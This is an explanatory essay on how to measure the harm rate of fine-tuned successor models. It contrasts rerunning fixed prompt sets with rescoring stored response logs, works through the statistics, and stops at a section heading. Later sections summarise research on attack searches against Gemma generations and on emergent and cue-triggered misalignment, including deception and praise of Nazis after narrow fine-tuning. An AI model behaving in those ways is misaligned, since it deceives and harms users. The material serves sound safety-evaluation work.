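# Fixed prompt sets and fixed response logs in the safety evaluation of successor models

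## What is stored and what is run in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful replies. The evaluator sends the model a list of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal. The evaluator then collects the replies and passes them to a judge, which decides which are harmful. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a model trained for this one decision) or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The result is usually a single percentage.

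Most developers carry out safety evaluations more than once, because they adapt a model to a new job or train a replacement. After the first evaluation, a developer has prompts, replies and verdicts from the earlier model, the predecessor, and needs to evaluate the later one, the successor. It can send the stored prompts, a *fixed prompt set*, to the successor and judge the new replies. Or it can score a *fixed response log*, which is the stored prompts together with the predecessor's replies. Both methods give a percentage over the same prompts, often from the same judge, so the results are easy to confuse. Only the first method measures the successor, because the second doesn't run it.

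### One row, five parts

Each row of a safety evaluation has a prompt, a model with its settings, a reply, a judge and a verdict. The prompt is everything the model receives, including any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and, in some test sets, the earlier turns of a stored conversation that the model must answer with a new reply.

The settings belong with the model because they change what it writes. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a switch that makes the model reason at length before it answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) flipped that switch without changing the weights or prompts. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the share of final answers that their judge labelled unsafe rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. An evaluator who wants to reproduce a row therefore needs the settings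 as well as the model.

Evaluation software tends to record a run's configuration along with its results. *Log Files*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, lists the task, model and generation settings recorded for each run, and the input, output, target and score recorded for each sample. The audit tool in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) also stores the judge model's identity, the test scenario version and the scoring rubric's configuration with the transcript.

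Leaving information out of an evaluation record limits how people can use it later. The 6,400 records behind Latif and colleagues' main fine-tuning comparison contain a prompt identifier, the benchmark name, a sample number and the judge's labels, but no reply text. Readers can use these records to recompute the percentages, but not to have a different judge label the same replies.

The two practices divide the row as follows.

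| Part of the row | Fixed prompt set | Fixed response log |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | stored | stored |
| Model and settings | successor, running now | predecessor, as it was then |
| Reply | new | stored |
| Judge | runs now | runs now, or ran earlier |
| Verdict | new | new, or stored |

In practice, the code for the two columns can differ by only a few lines. OpenAI's *Evaluations Example* applies both to one set of data. Its imaginary developer has stored twenty summaries of phone notifications, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Two runs grade these stored summaries. Two more take only the stored input messages and name GPT-4o as the model, so the platform generates new summaries with it. OpenAI plans to shut this platform down on 30 November 2026, but Inspect offers a similar choice. UK AISI's *inspect score* describes a command that scores a previous run and accepts a `--model` option. This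 option sets the model used for re-scoring, though a hurried user could mistake it for the model under test. Entering the successor's name there at most makes the successor a judge of the predecessor's replies.

### The harm rate

The number that all of this aims at is the harm rate, the share of replies that are harmful. Write $D$ for a distribution of prompts, $M$ for a model with its settings, and $h_j(x,y)$ for the verdict of judge $j$ on reply $y$ to prompt $x$: 1 if harmful, 0 if not. Then

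$$H_j(M,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h_j(x,y)\big].$$

To measure the harm rate, an evaluator draws many prompts from $D$, samples the model's reply to each, and averages the judge's verdicts. Latif and colleagues define their "unsafe rate" in the same way. A harm rate therefore depends on the model, the distribution of prompts and the judge. Changing the judge alone can change the rate substantially. When Latif and colleagues had three language models judge the same set of replies, Claude Haiku marked about 23% of them unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%.

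Nobody can average over all of $D$, so evaluators substitute something they have. A fixed prompt set replaces $D$ with a list $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$H_j^{\text{prompts}}(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[h_j(x_i,y)\big].$$

The expectation inside the sum is still over the model's own replies, and the evaluator approximates it by generating one or several replies to each prompt. A fixed response log replaces the model as well. With $y_i^{\text{old}}$ for the predecessor's stored reply to prompt $x_i$,

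$$H_j^{\text{log}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_j\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}}\big).$$

The successor $M$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the result is the same for every successor, including one that nobody has trained yet.

Substituting a list for $D$ also has a drawback, though a more familiar one. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark, and argues that some common ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty. The same distinction applies to harm. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a fixed prompt set. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the evaluator puts the prompts into the system under test, records its responses, and uses specialised evaluator models to decide which responses violate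 the guidelines. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* names three sources of uncertainty in the scores: the sampling of prompts, errors of the evaluator models, and variation in a system's responses to the same prompt. These are uncertainty about $D$, about $h_j$ and about draws from $M$. The third kind remains in a response log, because the evaluator has kept a single draw from the predecessor.

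### Twelve and forty-seven

In this invented example, a developer has 1,000 stored prompts and the predecessor's reply to each. The judge labels 12 of those replies harmful, a harm rate of 1.2%. The developer then fine-tunes the predecessor and sends the same 1,000 prompts to the successor. The same judge labels 47 of the new replies harmful, or 4.7%.

If the developer had rescored the log instead, the count would have been 12 for this successor or any other, however badly the fine-tuning had gone. A report that gave the harm rate after fine-tuning as 1.2% would then be wrong by a factor of almost four, even though the arithmetic was correct. If a stricter judge raised the count from 12 to 20, the developer would learn how the judges differ but nothing about the successor.

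Real judges don't always repeat their verdicts, so rescoring a log might give 11 or 13. Latif and colleagues found that this variation was small. Three language models that judged the same replies repeatedly agreed with their own verdicts 95% to 99% of the time. In a separate check, Claude Opus graded a set of saved replies five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of the judgments. Generating the replies again changed the results much more. One of their fine-tuned checkpoints (saved states of a model) had 11 unsafe replies out of 200 in that saved set, and 20 out of 200 in another run with the same prompts and matching recorded settings. They note that the re-graded table "is not an estimate of model safety", even though the log came from the model being evaluated.

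The invented gap of 35 is probably not due to that sort of luck. If the rows are independent, the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 7.5 replies by chance.

### Why the replies change when the prompts do not

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or style. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each possible reply is. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, fine-tuning it on school arithmetic can also change how it responds to a request for help with fraud.

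Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on versions of two general-purpose instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They put the same 440 unsafe requests to the original models and to 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. The harm rate rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same training questions, the harm rates were much lower, which suggests that most of the increase came from the new content rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

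*DataShield* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on comparing the internal activations of models before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. In the fine-tuned models, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but a score for the tendency to comply rose. This suggests that the models can still tell dangerous requests from innocent ones but have become more willing to comply with the dangerous ones. The evidence is a pattern in activations, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

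Adding a standard penalty to the predecessor's score cannot replace a new run, because the direction of the change is too unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on several tasks in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up from the same Canadian research institute. By the end of training, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as at the start, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had become more harmful on average. In the invented example, the successor could just as well have scored 5 as 47, and the score from the log would still have been 12.

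### Input coverage and output coverage

There are two different ways in which stored data can fail to represent the successor's behaviour, and the example contains both.

*Input coverage* is how well the stored prompts represent the situations in which people will use the successor or in which it may fail. If the developer wrote the 1,000 prompts for a general chatbot and then fine-tuned the model to advise on medication, few of the prompts may resemble what its users will ask. The count of 47 is still valid for those 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to other prompts. Poor input coverage affects both practices equally because both use the same prompts.

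*Output coverage* is how well the stored replies represent the replies that the successor would give. It matters only for the log, because someone who runs the successor gets its replies directly. Of the 47 prompts that drew a harmful reply from the successor, at most 12 had a harmful reply in the log. For the remaining prompts, at least 35, the log contains a harmless reply that the successor did not give. Better prompts would not fix this, because even a log built on a perfect sample of what users will ask could contain none of the successor's failures. Reweighting the old replies by their probability under the successor brings $M$ back into the formula, but it cannot supply a kind of reply that the log lacks.

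A new model's replies can differ greatly from those in a fixed log. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, some checkpoints began to answer safety prompts with a single character. An ordinary chatbot's log would contain few such replies. Running the prompts revealed this failure, but Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of the meaningless replies unsafe. Generating fresh replies therefore solves the problem of output coverage, but a judge validated on more normal replies may misclassify them.

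### Why people use each practice

The main advantage of a fixed prompt set is that it makes results comparable. If the predecessor and successor answer the same 1,000 prompts under the same settings and are scored by the same judge, a difference in their results cannot be due to one model receiving harder prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for others, so comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of this shared variation and makes the estimated difference more precise.

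A response log allows a different kind of comparison, between scorers judging the same replies. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* gives an example in which four language models grade one set of stored outputs. It recommends scoring separately while a scorer is being developed, because skipping generation saves time and computing costs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in business settings, used its log this way to rescore 20,022 earlier runs with a revised scorer. In one check, reclassifying 35 suspicious runs as safe moved the pooled safety score from 0.880 to 0.885. The change came only from the scoring, since the agents' behavior was already fixed in the log, and this makes the design right for testing a scorer.

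Cost is a weaker reason to reuse a response log than it seems. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that generating text is cheap, while trusted labels, such as those from human experts, are expensive. In their benchmark, a trusted label cost 16 times as much as an ordinary judge's score. A log that already has expert labels is therefore valuable, and I can see why a developer would want to keep using those labels after the model has changed. But the experts labelled the predecessor's replies. The successor's replies need new labels, which account for most of the cost of a proper evaluation.

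Landesberg and Narayan reserve evaluation from logs alone for cases in which nobody can run the model again. An outside researcher may have the predecessor's published transcripts but no way to query the successor. A developer with the successor on its own servers, however, can generate 1,000 replies and have them judged.

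## Running a fixed prompt set on the successor model

A developer who compares the successor with the predecessor on a fixed prompt set should change nothing but the model:

1. Freeze the prompts, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the judge, including the judge's own instructions and settings.
2. Run the successor several times on each prompt.
3. Run the predecessor again on the same prompts, the same number of times and under the same settings.
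4. Have the judge label both sets of replies.
5. For each prompt, subtract the predecessor's share of harmful replies from the successor's. Report the average of these differences with a confidence interval, a range computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

Rerunning the predecessor is worthwhile even if the developer already has a score for it, because that score may come from an older version of the judge, different serving software or a shorter limit on reply length. Any of these could produce a gap between the two models that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. The developer can also use the new run to check the measurement, since the predecessor's old and new scores should agree to within chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which compares two samples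 from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If nobody can run the predecessor any more, its stored replies can serve as the baseline, provided that the settings match and the current judge labels the replies again.

A developer can't always keep the prompt set fixed. While Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign text. The likely cause was ten test prompts about promoting political beliefs. The researchers finished the experiment without those ten, using 430 prompts instead of 440. When prompts are dropped like this, the predecessor's score has to exclude them too.

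### The paired difference

In the invented example, 12 of the predecessor's 1,000 replies and 47 of the successor's were harmful. Suppose that 8 prompts drew a harmful reply from both models. Then 39 prompts drew one only from the successor and 4 only from the predecessor. Write $d_i$ for the difference on prompt $i$, which is 1, 0 or −1 when each model replies once. The average difference is $(39-4)/1000$, or 3.5 percentage points, and its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

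$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.043-0.035^2}{1000}}\approx 0.0065.$$

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.2 to 4.8 points. If the developer had treated the two runs as separate experiments, it would have run from 2.0 to 5.0. Pairing requires no extra runs, and Miller (2024) recommends it whenever practical in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It narrows the interval only modestly here because the models share only 8 failures.

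An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the successor is as safe as the predecessor, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often eight published test suites would detect a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 22.6% of the time, and the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would detect it 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts per model, with separate samples and a one-sided test. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number. A developer who wants to claim that nothing got worse should therefore decide in advance how large an increase would be acceptable, then check whether the whole interval lies below it.

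### Noise from prompts and noise from replies

The choice of prompts and the variation between replies to the same prompt both add chance error to a measured harm rate, and a short formula separates the two.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the successor's reply to prompt $i$ is harmful. Write $s_b^2$ for the variance of $p_i$ between prompts, and $s_w^2$ for the average variance within a prompt, which is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ for a verdict of 0 or 1. Averaging $k$ replies to one prompt divides the within-prompt variance by $k$. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts then divides everything by $n$:

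$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left(s_b^2+\frac{s_w^2}{k}\right)=\frac{s_b^2}{n}+\frac{s_w^2}{nk}.$$

More replies reduce only the second term. However large $k$ becomes, the variance never falls below $s_b^2/n$, and only more prompts can lower that.

Suppose that 90% of prompts never draw a harmful reply from the successor and the other 10% draw one 47% of the time. The harm rate is again 4.7%, with $s_b^2\approx0.020$ and $s_w^2\approx0.025$.

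| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Replies in total | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.30 |

Five thousand replies, each to a different prompt, give a more precise estimate than a hundred thousand replies to the same thousand prompts. But good prompts take work to write, and someone who has inherited a fixed set may not be able to add any. In that case, collecting a few replies per prompt still helps, though collecting more soon stops improving the estimate.

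Repeated replies help more when comparing two similar models. The between-prompt term is then the variance of the *difference* in $p_i$, which is small if the same prompts are difficult for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 problems. With separate samples and one answer per problem, two models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaged answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, so the gain for safety tests may differ. A successor that has become dangerous on one group of prompts differs from its predecessor on those prompts, which raises the between-prompt term again.

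The between-prompt term disappears only when the developer cares about these exact prompts and no others, for example because each one reproduces a past incident. The prompts are then not a sample from a larger set, so enough replies to them will answer the question.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain families of paraphrases or many prompts built from one template. A model that fails on one member of a family will probably fail on others. With $m$ prompts per family and a correlation $\rho$ between verdicts within a family, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect in Anthropic's results on a reading test with many questions per passage, where allowing for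 the grouping tripled the standard error. A common remedy, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is to compute the interval by resampling whole families instead of single prompts.

### How many replies per prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how reliable a single reply is as evidence of a model's safety. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using every combination of five random seeds and four temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word; at 0 it always picks the most probable one. A judge model classified the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial compliance or compliance. The verdict varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

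Larsen then took the majority verdict over all 20 replies as the truth and calculated how often a single reply matched it. In the original version of December 2025, Larsen reported 92.4% and recommended at least three replies per prompt, which raised the agreement to 95%. In the October 2026 revision, Larsen reported 92.5% and specified that this figure is for Llama 3.1 8B alone, with all four temperatures pooled. The revision also lists AdvBench and HarmBench as the source of the requests, instead of BeaverTails. A single reply matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1, where using three replies raised the agreement to only 94.8%. Three replies are therefore a reasonable minimum when the temperature is low, but too few when it is high.

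Larsen's percentages concern the verdict on each prompt, so they don't imply that a harm rate based on single replies is wrong by 7.5 points. Errors on individual prompts largely cancel in an average, because some prompts that usually fail happen to pass and others that usually pass happen to fail. The majority verdict is also a poor guide to harm, so an evaluator who wants the harm rate should average the verdicts instead. For example, a prompt that draws 17 refusals and 3 harmful replies counts as a refusal by majority vote, though 15% of its replies are harmful.

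The better reason for collecting several replies is that they reveal prompts on which the model fails only some of the time. A user who receives a refusal can ask again. Larsen saw full compliance at least once for 454 combinations of prompt and model, and the median number of attempts a user would need among these was two.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise unless people will use the model at that temperature, because doing so can change the average score. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0. The score rises because the model now always answers correctly on questions it used to get right more than half the time. In a safety test, the same effect could turn a prompt that fails three times in ten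 into one that never fails. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical replies. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text in all five runs on only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the parallel arithmetic of graphics processors.

### When no reply is harmful

Suppose now that the successor gives no harmful reply to any of $n$ prompts. Its harm rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $H$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-H)^n$. The 95% upper limit $H_u$ is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

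$$(1-H_u)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because none of a small group of patients had a bad reaction.

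If a successor gives no harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.30%. A model with that harm rate would still give no harmful replies in about one test out of twenty. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57%, and a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies 59% of the time. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs 299,572 prompts with no harmful replies. Even with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that sends a million replies a day would produce ten harmful ones daily.

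Sampling ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts leaves the limit at 3/1,000 rather than lowering it to 3/10,000, because the harmful replies could all come from a small share of prompts that draw one every time. If that share is 0.25%, a random set of 1,000 prompts will include none of them about 8% of the time, and sampling more replies to the prompts in the set won't reveal them. Without some assumption about how harm is spread across prompts, the number of prompts is the only safe value for $n$.

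Published results can blur this distinction. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to someone using the model.

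### What the prompts are a sample of

The 3/n limit holds only for the distribution the evaluator drew the prompts from. If the prompts are a random sample of last month's user requests, it applies to requests like those. But researchers write most safety prompts by hand or keep them because they made an earlier model fail, so these prompts aren't a random sample of anything users do.

Kaur argues that a test can find no failures even when most of a model's replies in actual use are harmful. This would happen if the model failed only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test distribution but makes up most of actual use. The test data alone can't rule this out without knowledge of how the test prompts relate to real requests. The example is extreme, but Kaur did find a mismatch when comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations.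 The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests.

Those conversations were mostly ordinary use, so we can't use the comparison to judge whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. An adversarial set may well be harder than daily traffic, in which case a clean result is encouraging. But we can't use that result to put a numerical limit on the harm rate in use, and the set may miss failures that fine-tuning has introduced.

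For very rare harms, a deliberate search can be more informative than adding prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's replies, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, that is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed set that draw no harmful replies, when the aim is to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and measuring the real rates would require trying the campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the experts send a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies before it.

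### One fine-tuning run is one draw

Fine-tuning is partly random, so repeating it can produce a different successor. Fraser and colleagues examined how much this randomness affects safety scores. For each combination of model (Llama-3.2-1B or Mistral-7B-v0.3) and instruction dataset (Dolly or Alpaca), they repeated the training five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They generated replies at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and for some models they also repeated the test five times.

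Most developers would consider these changes too minor to mention. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, the harm rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Chance variation in the replies may explain some of that gap. But with one reply to each of the 440 prompts, this variation has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five tests that differed only in their replies would span less than five points on average. Although nine points is the largest gap among many, the seed probably accounts for a good part of it.

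Further passes through the fine-tuning data either raised the harm rate or left it elevated. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test without changing the model, scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A higher temperature raised the average harm rate of the fine-tuned Llama models, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with one training run could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service made it less harmful on average, though its scores also varied widely with the seed. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures to models trained there.

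A fine-tuned checkpoint is one of the many successors that the same data and settings could have produced. If a developer repeats the training $r$ times and averages the scores, the variance formula gains a term $s_t^2/r$, where $s_t^2$ is the variance of the true harm rate between training runs. Adding prompts or replies does not change this term because, as Wang points out, sampling randomness affects each question separately, while a training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once.

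The number of training runs needed depends on the developer's claim. If a developer tests one checkpoint and releases that same checkpoint, other seeds are irrelevant. A developer needs several runs to claim that fine-tuning on a certain dataset is safe, or to rely on the first month's result while retraining every month. Several runs can be cheap for small models. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on Dolly once cost Fraser and colleagues $37.95, so five runs would cost about $190.

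When a developer trains five candidate checkpoints, releasing the one with the lowest measured harm rate is sensible. But the scores are noisy, so the lowest will tend to underestimate that checkpoint's true harm rate. The chosen checkpoint needs another test on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

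## Harms of a fine-tuned model that a fixed prompt set can miss

More replies and more training runs make a harm rate more precise, but only for requests like those in the set. The set can reveal a harm in the successor only if it contains prompts on which the successor fails, and the predecessor may have answered those prompts safely. In the invented example, a developer who had kept only the 12 prompts on which the predecessor failed, to check that old faults were gone, would have found 8 of the successor's 47 failures.

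### Different models fail on different prompts

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much different models' failures overlap. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B; Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B; and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. About half the prompts were ordinary requests, and the rest were harmful requests or prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled 1,535 of the 41,944 replies harmful.

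| Models that gave a harmful reply | Prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one of the seven | 509 |
| Exactly one | 159 |
| All three Gemma models and no others | 43 |
| All seven | 18 |

Gemma 3 27B failed on about 370 prompts and Qwen 2.5 14B on about 90. Even if Gemma also failed on every prompt that Qwen failed on, a test set made from Qwen's failures would miss about 280 of Gemma's.

The 43 prompts that only the Gemma models failed on suggest that related models share weaknesses, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to shared training data and methods. A fine-tuned successor is more closely related to its predecessor than these models are to one another, so its failures probably overlap more. The study may also overstate the differences between models, because each model answered each prompt only once. Some of the 159 prompts that only one model failed on would probably have made others fail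 on a second try.

The prompts need to be run, because their labels are a poor guide to whether the replies will be safe. Each prompt's source had labelled it malicious or benign, and this label matched the judge's verdict on the reply in only 50.46% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.06. On a sample of 1,050 replies that two people also labelled, the match was 62.76% and kappa was 0.27. The judge agreed with the two people on 95.43% and 92.57% of that sample, so its errors explain little of the mismatch. Most of the mismatch came from malicious prompts that received safe replies. Part of it arises because two of the four sources define "malicious" to include prompt injections, which need not ask for anything harmful.

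### Attacks that worked on an earlier generation

Developers often keep attack prompts that worked on an earlier model and try them on the next one. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested how informative this is, using one model from each of four Gemma generations. Mitra used an automated search to collect attacks that scored highly against each model, then tried each collection on the other three. In the November 2026 revision, an attack counts as successful only if an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge finds that the reply is harmful and not a refusal.

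Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks succeeded against the model they were developed on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded against a model from another generation. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 2.4% on Gemma 4. A new search against Gemma 4 found attacks that succeeded 12.3% of the time overall and 53% of the time in the misinformation category. The stored attacks had therefore made Gemma 4 look safer than it was, although it was still the safest of the four models.

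The comparison is partly biased against the stored attacks, because the search selected each one for scoring well on its original target. The measurements are also rough. Mitra ran three searches per model and makes no claim of statistical significance. A larger judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

When Mitra sent 400 plain requests from HarmBench to the four generations as a baseline, the success rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. This ordinary fixed list showed the rise in harm at Gemma 3, although at a lower level than the searches did. The result seems to contradict Mitra's conclusion that static benchmarks would miss the rise entirely.

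### Harms that come with the new job

Fine-tuning often gives a model a job that general safety tests were not written for. In *SafeTune*, which describes their company's own auditing software, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions. On general harmful requests, its refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited illegal discrimination in lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

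Seth and colleagues don't give the number of lending prompts in their account of the case, but the lending percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth. If there were 24 prompts, refusals fell from two to none and biased replies rose from 16 to 23, so the rise in bias is the stronger evidence. The original model also did badly on this task, so the general test had missed a serious fault even before fine-tuning.

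The mix of topics in a prompt set can matter as much as its size. According to *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Gemma 3 complied with 44% of harmful requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% about surveillance. A set made up of four trafficking prompts for every surveillance prompt would show 25% compliance. Reversing the proportions would show 76%, with no change in the model. Even when the original and fine-tuned models answer the same prompts, a rise in harmful responses on a topic with few prompts will barely change the overall rate.

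Choosing a different well-known set doesn't reliably solve this. Seth and colleagues found that one medical fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a refusal score of 0.795 on HarmBench and 0.221 on AdvBench. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the choice of safety benchmark could change conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning.

### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

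Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause harms with no obvious connection to the task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on programming answers with hidden security flaws, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Their eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, became the standard fixed prompt set for testing it.

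Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that fine-tuning can cause both a general shift towards harmful behaviour and a shift that operates only when the prompt resembles the training data, for example by containing a code template. Either shift can make the replies in the training data more probable. Adding harmless examples can suppress the general shift while leaving the context-dependent one. The model then behaves well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembles the training data, and the bad behaviour can extend far beyond the training task.

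Dubiński and colleagues tested this by asking the standard questions with and without cues from the training data. For a model trained on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes, they changed the setting of a question about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip. For models trained on insecure code, they added an instruction to answer in a Python template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, including the 2025 result for insecure code alone.

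| Model and fine-tuning data | Standard questions | With cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | 0% | up to 8.7% on a single question |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |
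| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The last two results are less alarming than the others because further training on harmless chats removed most of the misbehaviour even when the cue was present, and the teaching data had almost no effect on GPT-4o. These are also small, artificial experiments with supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar pattern in more realistic reinforcement learning by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). There, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

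A fixed prompt set can also miss misbehaviour that needs no special cue, because it has no questions about that behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared the eight standard questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For two of the datasets, the average score on the standard questions was 0.00, but the larger test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination for one and 0.31 in deception for the other.

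Each shift is a fraction of how much worse the model could still get. If a model already deceived in 60% of its replies, a shift of 0.31 would raise the rate to about 72%. The original models had deception rates between 46% and 70% on these items, so 0.31 is a smaller change than it may seem. Domingues and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination. But they ran their larger test on each model before and after fine-tuning, so they could separate new misbehaviour from old.

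Emergent misalignment, too, can arise from harmless training data. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual but non-malicious preferences. The judge marked 54 of 918 coherent replies to the standard questions as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 after training on scatological ones. In this case, the standard questions did reveal misbehaviour that the training data gave little reason to expect.

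### Failures that earlier models never reached

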